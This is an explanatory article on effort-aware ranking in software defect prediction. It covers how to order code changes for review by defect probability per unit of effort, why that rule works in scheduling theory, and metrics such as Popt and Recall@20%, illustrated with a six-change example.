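# Effort-aware ranking: deciding what people inspect when they cannot inspect everything

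## Why inspection is rationed, and what a detector's score is for

Effort-aware ranking orders things for human inspection when people have time to inspect only some of them. It comes from software engineering, where a program predicts which parts of a code base are likely to contain defects and a team reads or tests the parts at the top of the list. The order depends on how likely each part is to have a real problem and how much work a person must do to check it. The same need arises wherever an automatic system flags more possible problems than people can check, for example in warnings from code-analysis tools, incoming bug reports or records of what an AI agent did. An item is a single thing to inspect, such as a file, a code change, a line, a warning, a report or a record.

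Teams ration inspection because they have limited time and staff. D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes (2012), in *Evaluating defect prediction approaches*, therefore describe the field of defect prediction as a problem of resource allocation, in which it makes sense to send people where the most bugs probably are. Arisholm, Briand and Johannessen (2010), in *A systematic and comprehensive investigation of methods*, studied a telecom company's Java system with more than 2,600 classes (units of code, here one file each). Between 30 and 60 engineers worked on it at any time, and it had gone through 22 major releases in eight years. As the system grew, its quality engineers felt they needed a better way to decide which classes deserved extra testing.

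*Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca, 2025) describes the usual process. A model scores every module of a system, where a module is a routine or any larger piece of code. The team analyses the modules that the model marks as probably defective and repairs the defects it finds. It releases the rest without further inspection, so any defects in them reach users.

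### Flags, precision and recall

A detector is a program that gives each item a score, and a higher score means a stronger suspicion. Every item that scores at or above a set threshold gets a flag. A flag on a defective item is a true positive. A flag on a clean item is a false positive, or false alarm, and wastes an inspection. A defective item without a flag is a false negative. Precision is the share of flags that are true positives, recall is the share of all defective items that get a flag, and prevalence is the share of all items in the pool that are defective. The inspection budget is the total human effort available for checking.

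Suppose 100 (1%) of a project's 10,000 code changes are defective. A detector flags 90 of them, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 clean changes, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 15%. The team has time to inspect 100 changes, assuming for now that each takes equally long, so it must still choose which of the 585 to inspect.

A hundred changes drawn at random from the whole pool would contain about one defect, while a hundred drawn at random from the flagged changes would contain about 15. If the scores rank the defective flagged changes above the clean ones, inspecting the top hundred will find all 90 flagged defects. Precision and recall at the threshold are the same whether the team inspects flagged changes at random or by score. The gap between 15 and 90 depends only on the order of the flagged changes, which a team loses if it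 keeps the flags but discards the scores.

Accuracy, the share of items the detector classifies correctly, is even less useful. It is about 95% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

The prevalence of defects matters as much as the quality of the detector. The table uses the same rates as the example (90% of defective changes flagged, 5% of clean ones) and varies only the number of defective changes among the 10,000.

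| Defective changes | Flags | True positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 500 (5%) | 925 | 450 | 49% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 3,050 | 2,700 | 89% |

With a fixed threshold, the workload varies with the number of items that arrive and the share of them that are bad, and the team controls neither. If people instead have a fixed budget, they start at the top of the ranking and stop when their time runs out. The score of the last item they inspect is in effect the threshold for that batch, and it varies from batch to batch. To set a threshold that leaves only 100 flags, a team would have to rank the changes and count down to the hundredth, then do so again for the next batch.

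Lavazza and colleagues put the budget version in symbols. Let the items in ranked order have sizes *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, where size (usually lines of code) is the effort proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for inspection effort. If the team gets through the first *k* items, it has spent a fraction

(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

of what inspecting everything would take. The available effort determines *k*, the largest number of top-ranked items that fits. An item that would overrun the budget stays out, because analysts take on whole modules only. Since items differ in size, a good order has to weigh each item's probability of a defect against the effort it demands.

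A plain threshold is good enough in some settings. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), Kamei, Shihab and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each code change was defective, and flagged every change above 0.5. Their open-source projects received 9.4 changes a day on average, about 1.9 of them defective. The model had a precision of 37% and a recall of 67%, so it flagged 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 were defective and 2.1 were false alarms. Kamei and colleagues consider two wasted checks a day tolerable, which seems fair for a project of that size. But the conditions were favourable, since there were few changes a day and a fifth of them were defective. Precision was very low on one of the commercial projects in the same study, a telephone switching system where roughly 2.5% of changes were defective.

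The cutoff of 0.5 also depends on how the training data was balanced. Of the 16,004 training examples in the telecom company's data, only 303 (1.9%) were faulty classes. Models trained on such lopsided data did worse, so Arisholm and colleagues trained on the 303 faulty examples and 303 clean ones drawn at random. Half of the training examples were then faulty, which justified a cutoff of 0.5. Kamei and colleagues balanced their training data in the same way. Faults are far rarer in the real pool, so a score of 0.5 from a model trained this way does not mean that half of the items with that score are defective. The scores may still put the items in a useful order, which is what matters to a team working down a list. Arisholm and colleagues similarly argue that someone who wants to focus testing cares more about the ranking of components than about how each one is classified, and would rather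 judge a model without first having to choose a cutoff.

### From classifying files to ordering code changes

Much early defect prediction sorted modules or files into two classes, defect-prone and not, and researchers evaluated the results with the measures above. In *Predicting fault-prone components in a Java legacy system*, Arisholm and Briand (2006) reported a model with false positive and false negative rates below 20%, but concluded that such statistics tend to inflate a model's potential usefulness. They proposed asking how much verification effort the predictions would save. For a new release, they estimated a saving of about 29% if the model had data on earlier changes and faults, and no saving without that data.

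Mende and Koschke demonstrated the problem most clearly, with a very simple model that sorts files by size, largest first. *Evaluation von Modellen zur Fehlervorhersage*, a short German summary of two of their earlier papers, reports the model's results on 15 public data sets, 12 from NASA projects and 3 from releases of the Eclipse programming environment. On average, the largest 20% of files contained 60% of the defects, a result not much worse than those of many published models. But those files also contained 64% of the lines of code, so inspecting them all would mean reading most of the system. With a budget of 20% of the lines, the model found 17% of the defects, less than the 20% that a random choice of files with the same total number of lines would have found. The reversal was most extreme in one NASA data set, where the largest 20% of files contained 95% of the defects, but the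 model found only 6% of the defects within 20% of the lines.

How much a file's length matters depends on what the team does with the list. Mende and Koschke consider the effort of a code review roughly proportional to the number of lines, but the effort of system and integration tests need not depend on file length. For those tests, ranking the largest files first is a serious competitor to elaborate models, which Mende and Koschke found often failed to beat it by a significant margin. For reviews, in *Effort-Aware Defect Prediction Models* (2010), they trained models to predict defect density, the number of defects per unit of effort, instead of only whether a defect was present. This clearly improved the predictions on the same data sets, but the rankings were still far from the best possible order, and Mende and Koschke left open whether the models would be worth using in practice.

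Meanwhile, researchers began working with smaller items. Just-in-time defect prediction means predicting, when a developer submits a code change, whether that change introduces a defect. Mockus and Weiss predicted the risk of changes to a large telecommunications system in 2000, and Huang, Xia and Lo (2018), in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, credit them with the first model of this kind. Kamei and colleagues gave the approach its current name and, as far as they knew, were the first to evaluate it with effort taken into account. Their study covered more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used the number of lines a change adds or deletes as a proxy for effort, and set the budget at 20% of the total. That figure is a convention based on earlier findings that about 80% of defects sit in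 about 20% of files, not on measurements of how much review teams can inspect.

The main reason to warn about changes rather than files is that a change has one author, who still remembers it on the day of submission. A warning about a file may come a year after someone broke it, when the author has forgotten the reasoning and the manager no longer knows whose change was at fault. In the Mozilla project, as many as 155 developers had touched a single file. A change is also usually much shorter than the files it touches.

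One objection to reviewing changes is that it means more reading overall, since a line that developers rewrite ten times before release could be reviewed ten times. Kamei and colleagues reply that a reviewer at the end of the cycle would have to reconstruct many of those intermediate steps anyway, and that the companies in their study already inspected every change. A ranking could only reduce the work for those companies. The reply is less convincing for a project that does not review every change.

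A budget of 20% of all changes assumes that all the changes are available to rank at once, but real changes arrive day by day and reviewers cannot wait for the year's list. Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that effort-aware evaluations have neglected this dependence on time and so overstate how well the methods perform and how applicable they are in practice.

### How past changes get their labels

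To train or grade a detector, researchers need to know which past changes were defective. Nobody records this when a change is committed, so in most studies of changes researchers work backwards from later repairs. The standard algorithm for this is called SZZ.

SZZ first searches the comments that developers attach to their changes for words such as "Fixed" or "Bug" and for bug report numbers. It looks up each number in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the change was a repair. It then compares the file before and after the repair to find the altered lines, and uses the version history to find the change that last touched them. SZZ labels that earlier change "defective".

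Each step can go wrong. A comment may contain the word "bug" when the change repaired nothing, and a developer may repair a defect without saying so. The last person to touch a line did not necessarily break it. If a repair only adds missing lines, there are no altered lines to trace. And a change whose defect nobody has found yet is labeled "clean", so a detector's correct flag on it counts as a false alarm.

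The confirmation step alone may greatly change the share of changes labelled defective. Kamei and colleagues had to skip it for two of their open-source projects, Columba and PostgreSQL, because the comments contained no bug numbers, so they relied on the keywords. They could apply it to Mozilla, where they labelled 5% of changes defective. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which did not require a matching bug report, had put the share at 29.9%. The earlier study also covered only a few hundred revisions per project, while the later one used the complete record, so labelling may not explain the whole gap. With the detection rates in the table above, going from 5% to 30% defective raises precision from 49% to 89% without any improvement in the detector.

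The meaning of "defective" also varies between projects. Studies of commercial software typically count only the defects that customers report after a release, while open-source data also include defects that developers caught during development. For the telephone switching system, experts had traced each failed update to its cause by hand, so Kamei and colleagues used those records in place of SZZ. In all eleven projects, a change counts once however many defects it introduced. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, regardless of severity, because the severity ratings in bug trackers tend to be unreliable.

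## Ranking by expected defects per unit of effort

To find as many defects as possible for its effort, a team inspects items in order of *p*/*c*, highest first, where *p* is the probability that an item is defective and *c* is the effort of inspecting it, measured in lines read or minutes. If no item has more than one defect, *p* is also the expected number of defects in the item, so *p*/*c* is the expected number of defects found per line or per minute.

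Suppose six code changes totaling 1,000 lines are waiting for review. The last column of the table shows whether each change is defective, which nobody knows until someone has read the change.

| Change | Lines (*c*) | *p* | *p*/*c*, per 100 lines | Truly defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | yes |
| B | 300 | 0.45 | 0.15 | no |
| C | 150 | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| D | 100 | 0.12 | 0.12 | no |
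| E | 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | yes |
| F | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | no |

The team can read 200 lines, 20% of the total, and works down its list until the next change no longer fits.

| Ranking | Order | Inspected | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| By *p* | A, C, B, E, D, F | none | 0 of 3 |
| By *p*/*c* | E, F, C, A, B, D | E, F, C | 2 of 3 |
| Size sorting (smallest first) | F, E, D, C, B, A | F, E, D | 1 of 3 |

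Ranking by *p* puts A first, and the budget runs out halfway through it. The team could skip A and inspect whatever still fits, and in this queue it would still end up inspecting C, E and F. With a budget of 400 lines, though, it would use all of it on A and find one defect, while a team ranking by *p*/*c* would find two in the first 200 lines.

The difference is also large on real data. In *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*, Guo, Shepperd and Li (2024) ran 61 experiments on public defect data, each with 16 learning algorithms. When reviewers could inspect 20% of the lines, ranking by *p* alone found 15% of the defective items on average, and ranking by *p*/*c* found 59%. But with *p*/*c*, reviewers would have gone through about 13 clean items on average before the first defective one, compared with about 2 when ranking by *p*,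 because small items can rank high even when they are probably clean. This is why change F, with a 5% chance of a defect, is second in the queue.

### The proof by swapping neighbours

The rule comes from scheduling theory. In *Various optimizers for single‐stage production*, Smith (1956) considered jobs that wait for one machine. Each job has a known processing time and a weight, which can represent the harm done by each hour of delay. To minimise the sum of each job's weight times its finishing time, Smith proposed running the jobs in order of weight divided by processing time, highest first. In code review, the reviewer is the machine, *c* is the processing time and *p* is the weight.

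The cost-effectiveness curve connects Smith's problem to inspection. It plots defects found against effort spent, and it rises in steps because a defect counts only when the reviewer has finished the item that contains it. Finishing an item raises the curve by *p* on average for the rest of the queue. If the whole queue has *T* lines and the reviewer finishes an item after *t* of them, the item adds a rectangle of height *p* and width *T* − *t* to the expected area under the curve. *T* is the same for every order, so the order with the largest expected area has the smallest sum of *p* × *t*, which is the sum that Smith minimised.

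Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, give the standard proof. Take any order in which item *i* comes immediately before item *j*, and swap the two. Item *i* now finishes *c*ⱼ lines later, which costs *p*ᵢ*c*ⱼ of area. Item *j* finishes *c*ᵢ lines earlier, which gains *p*ⱼ*c*ᵢ. Nothing else moves, because the pair takes up the same lines as before. The net gain is

*p*ⱼ*c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ (*p*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ),

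which is positive exactly when *j* has the higher ratio. An order with two neighbours out of ratio order is therefore never the best, and repeated swaps turn any order into the ratio order without ever losing area. In the ranking by *p*, for example, A comes immediately before C. Swapping them costs 0.80 × 150 = 120 and gains 0.60 × 400 = 240.

The six changes are expected to contain 2.32 defects, so the largest possible area is 2.32 × 1,000. Ranking by *p*/*c* covers 51% of it, sorting by size 45% and ranking by *p* 37%. Reversing the *p*/*c* order covers 25%, the least of any order. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) states both the rule and the general result that no order does worse than its reverse.

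The same order also suits some other goals. Suppose the team only wants to know whether a release contains any defect, and stops at the first one. Lenstra and Shmoys give the order that minimizes the expected effort of testing a system's components until one fails. If the tests are statistically independent, the components with the lowest effort per unit of failure probability should be tested first, which is the *p*/*c* order again. In the queue, the team would read 272 lines on average before stopping, compared with 459 if it ranked by *p*. Someone searching for an object hidden in one of several boxes should likewise open them in decreasing order of probability divided by search time. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) traces that result to an exercise in a 1957 book by Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to Smith's rule.

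But the rule depends on the goal. In the area calculation, each line of delay has the same effect whether it comes early or late. *A Fast Greedy Algorithm with a 0.45 Approximation Guarantee* (2026) treats a scheduling problem in which a job's value is divided by the time at which it is finished, so early delays reduce the value more than late ones. Swapping neighbours still shows which of two jobs should go first, but the answer now depends on how much time has already passed. By that paper's formula, F should come before E if the reviewer has read fewer than 50 lines, and E before F after that, so no fixed score for each change could produce both orders.

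### Equal costs, equal probabilities and cutoffs

When every item takes the same effort *c* to inspect, the rule ranks items by their probability *p* of being defective. If they all have the same probability instead, the rule sorts them from shortest to longest, which is known in scheduling as the shortest-processing-time rule. So a team that doesn't know which items are defective, and has no reason to think longer ones are more likely to be, does best by starting with the shortest. If *p* grew in proportion to *c*, all the ratios would be equal and every order would have the same expected area.

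A budget also amounts to a cutoff on *p*/*c*. With 200 lines, the last change that fits is C, at 0.40 expected defects per 100 lines, and the next is A, at 0.20, so a cutoff of 0.30 would select the same three changes. That cutoff means the team is willing to read up to about 333 lines per expected defect, which may be easier for a manager to judge than a percentage of the code.

No other selection of 200 lines has a higher expected yield. Everything the team reads has an expected yield of at least 0.40 defects per 100 lines, and everything it leaves out has at most 0.20, so swapping lines between the two groups cannot raise the expected total. This argument works only because the three changes fill the budget exactly.

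### When the next item does not fit

Suppose the team can read only 150 lines. In ratio order, it reads E and F first, which together have 50 lines and 0.35 expected defects. C has 150 lines and only 100 remain in the budget, so the team stops. Reading C alone would have been better, because it contains 0.60 expected defects.

Choosing whole items to maximise the total *p* within a fixed budget is the 0-1 knapsack problem. Morales and Martínez (2020), in *Expected Performance and Worst Case Scenario Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Method*, note that its yes-or-no version is a classic NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Smith's rule does not solve it, because the area under the curve is an average over all possible budgets, and the order with the best average need not be the best at each one.

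No order is the best at every budget here. With 50 lines the best choice is E and F, and with 150 it is C alone, but a reviewer who starts with E and F cannot finish C by line 150. The same problem arises in the theory of searching for lost objects. A search plan is "uniformly optimal" if it gives the highest probability of detection at every moment, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) cites a 1975 example in which no such plan exists.

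Following the ratio order falls short of the best selection by less than the *p* of the first item that does not fit, which is C in this example. Suppose reading two-thirds of C would find two-thirds of its expected defects. The best plan would then be to follow the ratio order and spend the last 100 lines on part of C, for a total of 0.35 + (100/150) × 0.60 = 0.75. No selection of whole changes can beat that total, because a team that may split changes can also choose not to. Stopping before C therefore loses at most the partial credit of 0.40, which is less than C's full 0.60. Karlin, Mathieu and Nguyen (2010), in *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack*, give a slightly looser bound, the largest value of any single item, and call it folklore.

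Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the loss is always less than one expected defect. That hardly matters to a team that inspects hundreds of changes, but it can be most of the yield when the budget covers only two or three. There are several simple remedies:

- The team can pass over the item that does not fit and continue down the list. With 150 lines it would add D, for a total of 0.47.
- It can compare the ratio order with the single most valuable item that fits, and take the better of the two. Morales and Martínez give the standard guarantee that this achieves at least half of the best possible total. Here it selects C, which is the best choice.
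- It can let the reviewer finish the item that crosses the limit. *Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (2021) includes a proof that the result is then at least as good as the best plan with split items, and that the overrun is at most the cost of one item. In the example the reviewer reads 200 lines instead of 150 and covers 0.95 expected defects.

### Defects that matter more than others

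If a defect in one item would do more harm than a defect in another, the team can give each item a severity weight *w* and rank by *w* × *p*/*c*. The same proof holds with *w* × *p* in place of *p*, and the area now measures expected harm avoided. The loss from an item that does not fit is then at most *w* × *p*, which can exceed 1.

Suppose change D handles passwords, and a defect there would do ten times the harm of a defect elsewhere. Its score rises from 0.12 to 1.20 per 100 lines, and it moves from last place to first. With a budget of 200 lines, the team now reads D, E and F, and C no longer fits. D turns out to be clean, so the team finds one defect instead of two, but given those weights, reading D was still the better choice beforehand. In practice, the weights are hard to obtain, and Kamei and colleagues used none because severity ratings are unreliable.

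Some researchers multiply *p*/*c* by other quantities, such as the number of developers who have worked on the code or how central a class is in the dependency network. Unlike severity weights, these quantities do not measure harm. Guo and colleagues warn that they can move the ranking further from the order it should approximate, which is defects per line, unless they are accurate and closely related to that order. If the model already used the same information to estimate *p*, multiplying by it counts it twice.

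### Large items sink

Change A is the most likely of the six to be defective, and it is defective, but it ranks fourth and a team that can inspect only 200 lines never opens it. Even if the detector gave A a probability of 1, its score would be 1/400, or 0.25 per 100 lines, still below C's 0.40. An item of *c* lines can never score above 1/*c*, so a cutoff of 0.40 per 100 lines excludes every change longer than 250 lines, regardless of what it contains.

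This follows from the goal of finding the most defects per unit of effort, and it is often acceptable, since a team can check several small changes in the time that A would take. It is a poor result if A's defect is too serious to release. The effect also matters in most real projects because sizes are very uneven. In all 61 test sets that Guo and colleagues used, the size distribution had a long tail of large items.

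Part of the problem comes from using a probability instead of the expected number of defects, which would be more accurate. A 400-line change may contain three defects, and a team that can estimate that number should use it in place of *p*. Severity weights can also raise a large item's rank. Otherwise the team has to set aside effort for large items outside the ranking, or split them into parts that it can score and inspect separately.

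### What the rule assumes

The proof assumes *c* is known before anyone starts reading. In practice, the team has only a proxy for effort, and errors in the proxy lead to errors in the ranking.

Ranking by *p* only requires that riskier items get higher scores. Ranking by *p*/*c* also depends on how much riskier one item is than another, such as twice or ten times, so a detector can order items perfectly by risk and still produce a poor order by *p*/*c*.

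The items should also be independent, in the sense that reading one doesn't change the defect probability or effort estimated for another. If the reviewer finds a defect in C, and the same author wrote both B and C in a hurry, B's probability should go up and the team needs to reorder the remaining items. Reading one item can also make a related one quicker to read, so the effort it takes depends on the order. Defects that tend to occur together don't by themselves change the expected area of a fixed order, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related.

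Sometimes a reviewer cannot understand one change without first reading another. Suppose E makes sense only after B. Lenstra and Shmoys show how to handle simple cases like this by joining the two changes into one block and scoring it by its total *p* over its total *c*. B and E together have 0.75 expected defects in 340 lines, or 0.22 per 100 lines, so the block belongs after C and just before A. Finding the best order is NP-hard when such constraints can take any form. The simple rule also assumes that the whole queue is there at the start. If items arrive over time and the reviewer must finish each one before starting the next, the general problem is again NP-hard.

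The rule also assumes that a reviewer who reads a defective item finds the defect. If reviewers miss some defects, the rule needs the probability that an item is defective and the reviewer notices the defect. Finally, the rule assumes that authors do not react to the ranking, for instance by changing the size of their submissions.

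## Measuring a ranking by the defects found within a budget

Researchers test a ranking by replaying it on past items that are already labeled. They go down the list, adding up the effort each item would have taken and counting the defective items they reach. Like the ranking rule, the replay assumes that the reviewer finds every defect in the items inspected, and it usually also assumes that effort is proportional to lines of code, as Lavazza and colleagues note. Plotting that count against the effort gives a cost-effectiveness curve, and most effort-aware measures reduce that curve to one number.

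### Drawing the curve

Suppose a pool has *M* items, of which *N* are defective. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if the item in position *i* of the ranking is defective and 0 if it is clean. After the first *k* items, the reviewer has spent a share *x*ₖ of the total effort, which is their combined size divided by the size of the whole pool, and has found a share *y*ₖ of the defective items:

*y*ₖ = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ) / *N*

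The curve joins the points (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ), starting from zero effort and zero defects. For the six-change queue from the previous section, in which A, C and E are defective, ranking by *p*/*c* gives the following points.

| After finishing | Effort spent | Defective changes found |
|---|---|---|
| E | 4% | 1 of 3 |
| F | 5% | 1 of 3 |
| C | 20% | 2 of 3 |
| A | 60% | 3 of 3 |
| B | 90% | 3 of 3 |
| D | 100% | 3 of 3 |

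Each defective change raises the curve by a third, but A has ten times as many lines as E. The curve's slope over an item is therefore proportional to the item's true defect density, and the curve is flat over a clean item.

The curve can rise in steps, as in the previous section, or in straight lines, so that inspecting half of a defective item counts as half a find. Straight lines add a triangle under the curve for each defective item, and the triangle is the same size wherever the item is ranked. The choice therefore changes the area under every complete curve by the same amount and does not affect comparisons between rankings. The areas below use straight lines.

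### Measures at a fixed budget

Suppose the reviewer has a budget of 20% of the effort and finishes *m* items within it, *n* of them defective. Huang and colleagues calculate three ratios from these counts:

- Recall@20% = *n*/*N*, the share of all defective items that the reviewer finds.
- Precision within the budget = *n*/*m*, the share of inspected items that are defective.
- PCI@20% = *m*/*M*, the share of all changes that the reviewer has to open.

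They introduced PCI@20% because a count of lines doesn't measure how scattered the work is. A team that reviews 10,000 one-line changes reads as many lines as a team that reviews a single 10,000-line change, but it has to switch between changes thousands of times.

The three ratios are linked by the prevalence of defects, *N*/*M*:

Recall@20% = precision × PCI@20% / prevalence.

A ranking can reach high recall by choosing items well or by fitting many items into the budget. When Huang and colleagues tested size sorting on six open-source projects, using two months of changes at a time, it had an average recall of 66% but a precision of only 17%. To get that recall, a reviewer would have had to open more than 85% of all changes, most of them tiny.

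PofB20 counts defects instead of defective items. It is the number of defects in the inspected items divided by the number in the whole pool. If C contained four defects and A and E one each, someone following the *p*/*c* ranking would find two of the three defective changes (67%) but five of the six defects (83%). PofB20 equals Recall@20% when every defective item has exactly one defect. Guo and colleagues use Recall@20% because some public data sets do not include the number of defects in each item.

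PofB is often defined for a particular ranking. Çarka, Esposito and Falessi (2022), in *On effort-aware metrics for defect prediction*, calculate it as the share of defective items that a reviewer finds when going down a list sorted by *p* alone. They propose a normalised version, NPofB, for a list sorted by *p*/*c*. The detector is the same in both cases, so the difference between PofB20 and NPofB20 comes from how the reviewer uses its probabilities. In the queue, PofB20 is 0 and NPofB20 is 2/3.

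A team may have a target instead of a budget. Effort@20%Recall is the share of effort needed to find 20% of the defective items, which is the smallest *x*ₖ for which *y*ₖ is at least 0.2. Lower is better. The queue has three defective changes, so finding one is enough to pass 20%, and the measure is the share of effort spent by the time the reviewer finishes the first defective change. This share is 4% for *p*/*c*, 5% for size sorting and 40% for *p*.

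IFA, the number of initial false alarms, matters because reviewers may stop using a tool if its first suggestions are all wrong. If the first defective item is in position *j*, then IFA = *j* − 1. The formula in Huang and colleagues' paper instead uses the number of changes inspected when the first defective one is found, which is always at least 1. Their results include many zeros, so they evidently did not count the defective change.

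### Scoring the whole curve

Popt compares a ranking with the best possible ranking of the same pool, which runs in order of falling true density. For the queue, that means E, C and A, followed by the three clean changes in any order. Its curve reaches the top after 59% of the effort. Mende and Koschke's original Popt, as Çarka and colleagues report it, subtracts the area between the two curves from 1:

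Popt = 1 − [Area(optimal) − Area(ranking)].

The optimal order has an area of 0.825, compared with 0.818 for *p*/*c*, 0.648 for size sorting and 0.485 for *p*. The scores are therefore 0.993 for *p*/*c*, 0.823 for size sorting and 0.660 for *p*.

A score of 0.660 is hard to judge without knowing how low the score can go. The worst order, which runs in order of rising true density, has an area of 0.175, so even that order gets a Popt of 0.35 here. In another pool the minimum would be different. Guo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues therefore use a normalised version, which divides by the gap between the best order and the worst:

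Normalised Popt = 1 − [Area(optimal) − Area(ranking)] / [Area(optimal) − Area(worst)].

Normalised Popt runs from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best. Reversing a list rotates its curve by half a turn, so an area of *a* becomes 1 − *a*. An order and its reverse therefore have an average area of 0.5, so random orders do too, which corresponds to a normalised Popt of 0.5. The scores for the queue are 0.990 for *p*/*c*, 0.728 for size sorting and 0.477 for *p*. Ranking by *p* is thus slightly worse than a random order on average, which was not obvious from its original score of 0.660. Papers call both versions Popt, so a reader needs to check the formula before comparing scores.

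Huang and colleagues mistakenly swap the two reference orders in their text, describing the optimal one as ascending by defect density. Their formula is correct, but a program that followed the description would return 1 minus the true score, so *p*/*c* would score 0.010 instead of 0.990.

Çarka and colleagues point out that Popt is hard to interpret, because a detector with twice the Popt does not bring twice the benefit. Popt also averages over every budget from nothing to the whole pool, and most of that range is irrelevant to a team that can read a fifth of the code. Huang and colleagues left Popt out of an earlier version of their study for this reason. They later added Popt@20%, which uses only the areas up to 20% of the effort.

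One ranking can score higher than another on normalised Popt but lower on Popt@20%. LT, which needs no training, puts changes to the shortest files first. CBS+ uses a trained model to divide the changes into probably defective and probably clean, sorts each group by *p*/*c*, and puts the probably clean group second. In Huang and colleagues' tests on successive periods, LT had the higher normalised Popt on average (0.712 against 0.646), but CBS+ had the higher Popt@20% (0.426 against 0.327).

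This is because CBS+ places large changes from the first group ahead of small changes from the second. On the Eclipse Platform project, its curve rose fastest until about 25% of the effort, then slowed until about 70% while the reviewer worked through those large changes. A team with a budget of 20% would stop before the slowdown, so CBS+ would serve that team better despite its lower Popt.

When the curve is cut short, the score depends on how the curve is drawn. On the six-change queue, size sorting has a Popt@20% of 0.673 with straight lines and 0.882 with steps. The scores differ because straight lines give credit for changes the reviewer has only partly read. The difference matters less in a large pool, where a single item takes up little of the budget.

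### Which ranking comes out best

The table gives all the scores for the three rankings of the queue. The last two rows show measures from outside effort-aware research.

| Measure | *p*/*c* | Size sorting | *p* | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | higher |
| Precision within the budget | 0.67 | 0.33 | undefined | higher |
| PCI@20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | lower |
| Effort@20%Recall | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.40 | lower |
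| IFA | 0 | 1 | 0 | lower |
| Popt (original) | 0.993 | 0.823 | 0.660 | higher |
| Popt (normalised) | 0.990 | 0.728 | 0.477 | higher |
| Popt@20% | 0.962 | 0.673 | 0.189 | higher |
| ROC area | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.89 | higher |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.97 | higher |

Size sorting is better than ranking by *p* on recall and Popt but worse on IFA. Ranking by *p* has an IFA of 0 because the first change in its list, A, is defective, even though A does not fit the budget. It also has the best possible PCI@20%, because the team does not finish inspecting any change.

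IFA depends only on the position of the first defective item. If E and F changed places in the *p*/*c* order, IFA would go from 0 to 1 while recall within the budget stayed the same. IFA also tends to grow with the size of the pool. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, sorting by size had an average IFA of 68 on two months of changes, 320 on a tenth of a project's changes and 3,203 on whole projects. Recall rose only from 66% to 75%, so the increase in IFA mostly reflects the greater number of tiny clean changes in a larger pool.

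Recall@20% uses a budget set by convention, and a small change to that budget can alter the comparison. With a budget of 190 lines, the team would find one defect using either *p*/*c* or size sorting. At 200 lines it would find two with *p*/*c* and one with size sorting, and at 300 lines it would find two with either. These jumps are large because the queue is so short. They would be much smaller in a pool of thousands of changes, but which of two rankings is better could still change as the budget grows.

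ROC area, a common measure of classifiers, is the area under a plot of the share of defective items flagged against the share of clean items flagged, as the threshold varies. It equals the share of defective-clean pairs in which the defective item ranks higher. In the queue, that is eight of the nine pairs when ranking by *p* and seven when ranking by *p*/*c*. Ranking by *p* therefore has the higher ROC area, even though it finds no defects within the team's budget.

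Discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines, gives each defective item a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), so defective items near the top count for more. The normalised version divides the total by the highest total possible. This measure also puts *p* first, because it depends only on how many items come before a defective one, not on how long they take to read. Çarka and colleagues make the same objection to ROC area, precision and recall at a threshold, which all treat every item as taking the same effort to inspect.

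ROC area works well when that assumption holds. If every item takes the same effort and the prevalence is *π*, the area under the cost-effectiveness curve is

*π*/2 + (1 − *π*) × ROC area.

The best order has a ROC area of 1 and the worst has 0. Putting these values into the formula for normalised Popt cancels *π* and leaves exactly the ROC area. So normalised Popt can be seen as ROC area adjusted for unequal effort, and any gap between the two on the same ranking comes from differences in item size.

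### How the choice of measure affects published comparisons

Çarka and colleagues examined how often researchers used effort-aware measures. They searched five software engineering journals for papers on defect prediction and kept 152 studies. Of these, 132 used none. Twelve of the other 20 used only one, and seven gave a measure a name that did not match its original definition. The review left out conference papers, which might have omitted measures for lack of space.

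The names of these measures are easy to confuse. PCI@20% is called PMI@20% when the items are modules and PFI@20% when they are files, and some papers call Recall@20% "ACC". Even a correct name may not be enough to identify the formula a paper used, since Popt, for example, has two versions.

In the same study, Çarka and colleagues compared PofB with NPofB on 12 open-source and two industrial projects. They trained ten learning algorithms to predict defects in each release from all the earlier ones, which gave 71 pairs of training and test data. The table shows the average relative gain from ranking by *p*/*c* instead of *p*, calculated as (NPofB − PofB)/PofB, and how often the same algorithm was best by both measures.

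| Share of code inspected | Average relative gain | Same algorithm best |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 414% | 15% |
| 20% | 224% | 12% |
| 50% | 78% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% | 29% |

At a budget of 20%, the share of defective classes found more than tripled on average. The gain shrinks as the budget grows because any two rankings select much the same code when the reviewer can read nearly all of it. The phrase "by orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract overstates even the largest average gain, which was roughly a fivefold increase. An average of ratios is also sensitive to cases where PofB is close to zero, and Çarka and colleagues suggest that the gains varied so widely between projects because some started with very low scores. In the six-change queue, the relative gain is undefined because PofB20 is 0.

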